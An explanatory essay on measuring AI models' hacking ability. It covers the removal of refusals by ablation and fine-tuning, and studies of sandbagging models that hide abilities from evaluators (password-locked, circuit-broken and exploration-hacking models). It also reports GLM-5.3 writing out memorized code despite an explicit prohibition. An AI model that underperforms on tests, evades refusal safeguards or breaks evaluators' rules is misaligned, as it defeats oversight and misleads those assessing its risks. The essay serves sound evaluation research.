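On the other hand, the tests give the model a lot of help. In "The Last Ones", the model starts with access to the network, and the range's builders made sure a route to the end exists. There are no active defenders, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. ExploitBench gives the model the vulnerable program and the patch that fixes the flaw, so the model doesn't have to find the flaw itself. Real attackers often lack this information, though they sometimes have it because software companies publish patches before every customer has installed them.

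Evaluators also have better equipment and more expertise than most users of stripped models. They can afford servers for the largest models, notice when a faulty template has garbled the instructions, and let an agent use 100 million tokens. Someone who pays $20 a month for a stripped model may not know what to ask for. The institutes' scores are probably higher than this user could achieve, even though the institutes left the refusals in.

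The scores also overstate what API users of closed models can do, because those users can't switch off the classifiers. They are most likely to understate what a skilled team with open weights or a government that has stolen a closed model could do, because either could remove the refusals, train the model further and work on it for much longer than the evaluators did. Even these attackers would find a well-defended company harder to break into than a range without defenders, and the institutes' tests don't measure how much harder.

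## How far the resulting upper bounds can be trusted

A model that solves 37 of 100 hacking tasks after an evaluator has removed its refusals can solve at least those 37, and perhaps more. Trying another removal method can raise the best score but can't lower it, so the best score over all methods tried is a lower bound on the model's ability. Treating it as an upper bound requires assuming that the attacker the evaluator has in mind could do no better.

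Let T be everything the evaluator tried and A everything the attacker could do with their access and budget. If the attacker could do everything in T, then

best score over T ≤ best score over A

An upper bound needs the opposite inequality, which no test can establish on its own because A includes methods that nobody has tried or even invented. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) make a similar point about prompts in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They count a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt that contains a French-English dictionary, for example, would not be a reasonable test of translation. Under this definition, it is hard to show that a model lacks an ability, because nobody may have found the right prompt yet.

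OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, treats any one-time test result as a lower bound on what people may later get out of a model. OpenAI takes this view even though it plans to test versions of its models that hardly ever refuse, with the best agent software available, and to fine-tune them if it is going to release the weights. The blog AI Lab Watch objects, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, that the whole point of evaluations is to find an upper bound.

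OpenAI's logic is right, but anyone deciding whether to release a model needs to know how bad the outcome could be, and they can't learn that from a lower bound. OpenAI's answer is to watch for better methods and reassess its tests as needed. That is reasonable for a closed model, since the company can add safeguards or withdraw it, but it works much less well for an open-weight model because nobody can recall the copies.

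### Testing harder than the attacker can

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) estimate what an attacker could get out of a model with prompts by using a harsher test, attacking the model's activations and weights. They apply the same principle as engineers who design buildings to carry several times the expected load.

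They trained Llama 3 8B with eight unlearning methods meant to make it forget hazardous biology, and saved versions at several stages, for a total of 65 models. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five prompt attacks and six attacks on the activations or weights. The better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. AISI also contributed a private prompt attack that most of the team had never seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65.

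This is decent support for an upper bound on what people can achieve if they can only send prompts. If a fine-tuned copy of a closed model solves 40% of a test, the model's customers probably won't get past 40% with jailbreaks. The private attack had five exceptions, though, and all 65 models came from one small model and answered multiple-choice questions about biology. A customer attempting a long hacking task can also build better agent software around the model, and fine-tuning doesn't replace that software.

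An attacker who has the weights already has the fullest access possible, so an evaluator can only go further by spending more money or using more skilled people than the attacker would, as OpenAI tried to do in its worst-case study. An upper bound for a weight thief therefore depends mostly on a judgement about future methods and the thief's resources, and much less on the test.

### Combining two versions of a model

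The model in the earlier example refuses 30 of 100 tasks and solves 28 of the other 70. Suppose the evaluator ablates its refusals and runs the edited version once. The edited version solves 24 of the 28 tasks that the original solved, 2 of the 42 that the original tried and failed, and 7 of the 30 that the original refused.

| Tasks | Solved by original | Solved by edited version | Solved by at least one |
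|---|---|---|---|
| 70 attempted by the original | 28 | 26 | 30 |
| 30 refused by the original | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| All 100 | 28 | 33 | 37 |

An attacker with the weights can keep both versions, so 37 is a better estimate than 33 of what they could do. But 37 comes from two runs and 28 from one, and a second run of the original might also have solved something new.

Suppose the unedited model always solves 20 of the 70 tasks, solves each of another 16 half the time, and never solves the other 34. In one run, it would solve 20 + 8 = 28 tasks on average. In two runs, it would solve three quarters of the 16 uncertain tasks at least once, for an average total of 20 + 12 = 32. A second run of the unedited model would therefore add four tasks, twice as many as the edited model added on the same 70.

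So the evaluator has to run the original twice before comparing its result with 37. If the original solves 32 tasks across both runs and refuses the same 30 again, the edited version adds five tasks, not nine.

Developers also combine runs in the scores they publish. Z.ai says on its *GLM-5.3* page that it tested each ExploitBench task across three revisions and credited the model with every capability it reached in any of them. That is a sensible measure for an attacker who gets three tries, but it is not comparable with a score from a single run.

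On the 70 tasks that the original attempted, the edited version solved 26 instead of 28, a loss of about 7%. This could easily be luck. The two versions had different results on only six tasks, of which the original solved four and the edited version solved two. If each of those six tasks was equally likely to go either way, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be 44/64, or 69% (McNemar's test), so the result is practically no evidence of damage. It doesn't rule damage out either, because with only six such tasks the test could detect only a very large effect.

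If the 7% loss is real and applies equally to the refused tasks, an undamaged model would have solved 7/0.93, or about 7.5, of them instead of 7. This correction is tiny, and the 23 refused tasks that the edited version failed matter much more.

### Why the edited version may still fail

The edited version may have failed some of those 23 tasks because it still refused them, rather than because it lacked the skill. If the transcripts show that it openly refused six, it could have solved anywhere from zero to six of them had it tried, so the range becomes 37 to 43 successes. This range is too narrow if the evaluator mistakes a half-hearted attempt for a sincere one.

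Damage that affects only dangerous requests, as with the defence Young describes, wouldn't show up on the 70 tasks the original model attempted. Such damage is less likely if the fine-tuned model solves roughly the same refused tasks as the ablated one.

The agent software may also be too weak, or the budget too small. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a model to bring out its abilities doesn't show what it would gain from better tools, better agent software or a very large training run. Even when a score stops rising with more tokens, as GLM-5.2's roughly did when AISI tested it on "The Last Ones", a better agent might have kept improving.

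Evaluators often can't tell whether a model lacks an ability or the attack failed to bring it out. One of the unlearned models that Che and colleagues attacked answered 57% of the biology questions after the most effective of the 11 attacks, while the original model had answered 70%. Either unlearning had removed some of the knowledge, or none of the 11 attacks was good enough to recover it.

### Models with a known hidden ability

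To find out how much a method misses, researchers need a model whose true ability they know. They can make one by training a model to hide an ability it is known to have. This is also the best available way to study sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. A sandbagging model is in effect refusing without saying so, which is a particular problem for evaluators because the model may do it only when it is being tested.

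Greenblatt and colleagues built password-locked models. Each model learned to answer as well as it could when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The researchers could then measure the hidden ability with the password and try to recover it without the password.

Fine-tuning on a single good solution often recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and mathematics, where the answers are long. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples. Training on one subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each had its own password.

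When the solutions came from a weaker model, part of the ability stayed hidden no matter how many the researchers used. This could become a problem for measuring hacking ability, because the most capable models may be able to write exploits that no available expert or older model can demonstrate.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to check answers. It recovered most of the programming ability but did worse in mathematics, because the locked model imitated a weak model that rarely solved the problems, which left few correct answers to reward.

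### Later tests with hidden abilities

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for recovering hidden abilities, including prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations. It tested them on password-locked models and on circuit-broken models, which are trained to divert their activations on certain subjects so that they no longer answer coherently. According to the summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities, but steering failed, and only fine-tuning worked on code generation. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore recommended fine-tuning.

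Le and colleagues then showed that changing activations can work after all, at least on multiple-choice questions. Refusal ablation sets an activation's component along a direction to zero. They set it to the value *t* that it has when the model answers honestly:

x' = x − v(v·x) + *t*v

Here v is the direction that separates honest answers from sandbagged ones. With *t* = 0, this is the ablation formula.

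In a small Qwen model, the component was about −28 with the ability locked and +68 with it unlocked. The ability came back only when the component passed roughly +30, about 60% of the way from the locked value to the unlocked one. Ablation sets the component to zero, which is below that threshold, so it recovered only 26% of the hidden accuracy. In another Qwen model, the unlocked value was close to zero, and ablation recovered 93%. Setting the component to its unlocked value recovered at least 94% in all eleven of the password-locked models that Le and colleagues built.

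This result is a warning for anyone who relies on ablation, but the new method is hard to use on a model that is actually sandbagging. It needs only two to five pairs of honest and sandbagged examples, but the researchers could get the honest ones because they had the password. An evaluator who suspects a model of hiding an ability usually has no honest examples. The right direction also depends on how the model came to underperform, so the evaluator can't simply reuse one found for another kind of sandbagging. None of these edits restored coherent answers in circuit-broken models.

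Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, also used models from *The Elicitation Game*. The table shows each method's accuracy on two locked and two circuit-broken versions of Mistral. The last method, which is their own, trains only the attention heads (small units within the attention part of a layer) whose links to related heads weaken most when a model underperforms.

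| Method | Locked, base model | Locked, chat model | Circuit-broken, base model | Circuit-broken, chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the answer | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Five examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Random noise in the weights | 16% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| LoRA | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
| Full fine-tuning | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Training selected attention heads | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

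No method was best on all four models. An evaluator who used only full fine-tuning would have measured 18% on the locked chat model, although five examples in the prompt got 51%. On the circuit-broken base model, the same five examples got only 27%, while fine-tuning got 58%.

The fine-tuning results seem to contradict those of Greenblatt and colleagues, who found fine-tuning very effective. Part of the reason may be that fine-tuning with few examples gives inconsistent results. On the locked base model, the results of full fine-tuning varied by about 17 points around their average over five trials. One failed attempt at fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden ability.

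### Hidden hacking ability

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that included capture-the-flag tasks. One team trained five models, two of which hid abilities, and a second team had to work out which two. To count as hiding an ability, a model had to score at least ten points higher with a password, and the difference had to be statistically significant under McNemar's test on 100 samples.

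The second team spent up to 160 hours prompting the models, reading transcripts and measuring activations, and classified one of the five models correctly. It then had up to 80 more hours, when it could also train the models, and classified two correctly. Prompting mostly misled the team, because some of the harmless models improved with different prompts as much as the ones that were hiding something.

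The team also fine-tuned the models to stop refusing. Refusals fell to nearly zero, but neither of the two sandbagging models improved, and scores on most tests got worse. An evaluator who had only counted refusals would have concluded that the scores now reflected the models' full ability. Taylor and colleagues note that this kind of training did recover hidden abilities in some earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game*, but those studies often used training data much closer to the test.

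Fine-tuning on a single correct solution from the test recovered all the hidden ability in both models, Cedar and Oak. Cedar underperformed on many tests, and training it on a science question raised its capture-the-flag score by 17 points. Oak underperformed only on the capture-the-flag tasks, and training it on other tests did not raise its score there. Training only on harmless data would probably miss an ability hidden the way Oak's was.

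Reinforcement learning can fail to bring out a model's abilities if the model avoids successful answers during training. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this, and reinforcement learning did not bring out their abilities, although fine-tuning on example solutions quickly did.

Researchers trained nearly all of these models to underperform. The experiments are good evidence about what the methods can miss, but they don't show that any released model hides its hacking ability. The experiments may also overstate how well the methods work. Taylor and colleagues warn that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that works out for itself when to underperform.

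### Scores that are too high

Fine-tuning revealed that Oak had been deliberately underperforming, but it also overstated by how much. Training on one solution raised Oak's capture-the-flag score by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. The other 22 points came from new skill or from ability the model hadn't been using even with the password. Fine-tuning also raised the scores of some models that weren't deliberately underperforming, by 10 points in two cases.

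Choosing the best of several results adds another error, because the highest score is usually partly luck. The team trained each model repeatedly on its one solution and kept the training stage with the highest test score. In the worked example, where the model has an even chance of solving each of 16 tasks, chance moves a single run's score by about two tasks either way. If an evaluator makes five versions with the same ability and reports the best one, the reported score will average about 30 instead of 28. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing the version on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another.

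### GLM-5.3 and remembered code

A model may also reach the right answer in a way that makes it look more skilled than it is. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests that Irregular published in October 2026. Irregular tested the released version of GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios based on real incidents. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In Irregular's earlier testing, GLM-5.2 completed none.

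GLM-5.3 refused nothing, so removing refusals probably wouldn't have raised its result much. The result is still imprecise, because three successes in 13 scenarios are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 8% to 50%.

The cheating in the headline occurred in other tests, in which the model had to find flaws that Irregular had planted in open-source programs. GLM-5.3 had evidently learned some of the original code in training, so it could look for the flaws by comparing that code with the altered program. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the answer. Irregular had not forbidden this. In a separate set of tests, Irregular explicitly prohibited the model from writing out remembered code, but GLM-5.3 repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to reach correct answers.

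Throwing out 80% of the successes would be wrong, because in some runs the remembered code only supported a finding the model had already made. How much memory inflates the score also depends on the attacker's target. An attacker would get the same help from the model's memory when looking for a flaw recently added to a well-known open-source program, but not when attacking a company's private code or looking for a flaw that has been in the program all along.

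Cutting off the internet prevents the model from looking up solutions, which is why Z.ai let its agent reach only a few essential websites in one of its own tests of *GLM-5.3*. But the model can still recall code it memorized during training. To limit the effect of memory, an evaluator can use programs written after the model's training or programs that were never public.

### Ranges without defenders

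Most cyber ranges have no active defenders, which makes scores too high. For an upper bound, that error is on the safe side, but evaluators can't assume it cancels the errors that make scores too low. Nobody has measured either kind of error for most tests, and they affect different things. Defenders make a whole attack less likely to succeed, but they have little effect on whether a model can write an exploit on an attacker's own computer. The lack of defenders may also distort comparisons between models, because a model that sets off every alarm isn't scored lower than one that sets off few.

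### What evaluators should report

A score from a model without refusals is hard to interpret if the evaluator publishes nothing else. *TamperBench* (2026) is a partial example of better reporting. It collects many attacks on a model's safeguards in one toolkit and measures both harmful compliance and general ability after each attack. Reports on hacking should also measure ability on hacking tasks.

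The table shows what a fuller report could contain, using the worked example and some invented details.

| What to report | Worked example |
|---|---|
| Attempt rates, checked against transcripts | Original 70%, edited version 94% |
| Tasks that the original never refused | Original 28 of 70, edited version 26 of 70 |
| Original with the same number of tries | 32 in two runs |
| Both versions, one run each | 37 |
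| Results of several methods on the refused tasks | Ablation 7 of 30, fine-tuning 6 of the same 7 |
| Attacker | Has the weights, $5,000 of computing and two tries per task, but no expert help |
| 95% interval for the combined score | 28% to 46% |
| Tasks still refused | 6, so the score could be as high as 43 |

The interval comes from the usual formula for a proportion *p* measured on *n* tasks:

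*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With *p* = 0.37 and *n* = 100, the 95% confidence interval is 37% plus or minus 9.5 points. This assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the kind of hacking the evaluator cares about, which is rarely quite true. The interval also accounts only for chance, so an attacker with a better method could exceed the top of it, however many tasks the evaluator used.

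The success rate on the refused tasks should have its own confidence interval, because those tasks are the reason for removing refusals and there are usually few of them. For 7 successes out of 30, a version of the formula suited to small samples gives an interval of roughly 12% to 41%.

From these figures, the evaluator can report that an attacker with two tries per task could solve about 37 of the 100 tasks. The evaluator can also say that such an attacker would probably solve no more than 43, but only if the report states the assumptions behind that limit: the failed attempts were genuine, the edit did no hidden damage, and an attacker with $5,000 could not find a much better method or build much better agent software.

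An upper bound should also be dated, especially for an open-weight model. An evaluator who followed the advice of *The Elicitation Game* in 2025 would have had good reason to leave out edits to activations. But in August 2026, Le and colleagues used such edits to recover at least 94% of the ability hidden in two of that study's locked models.
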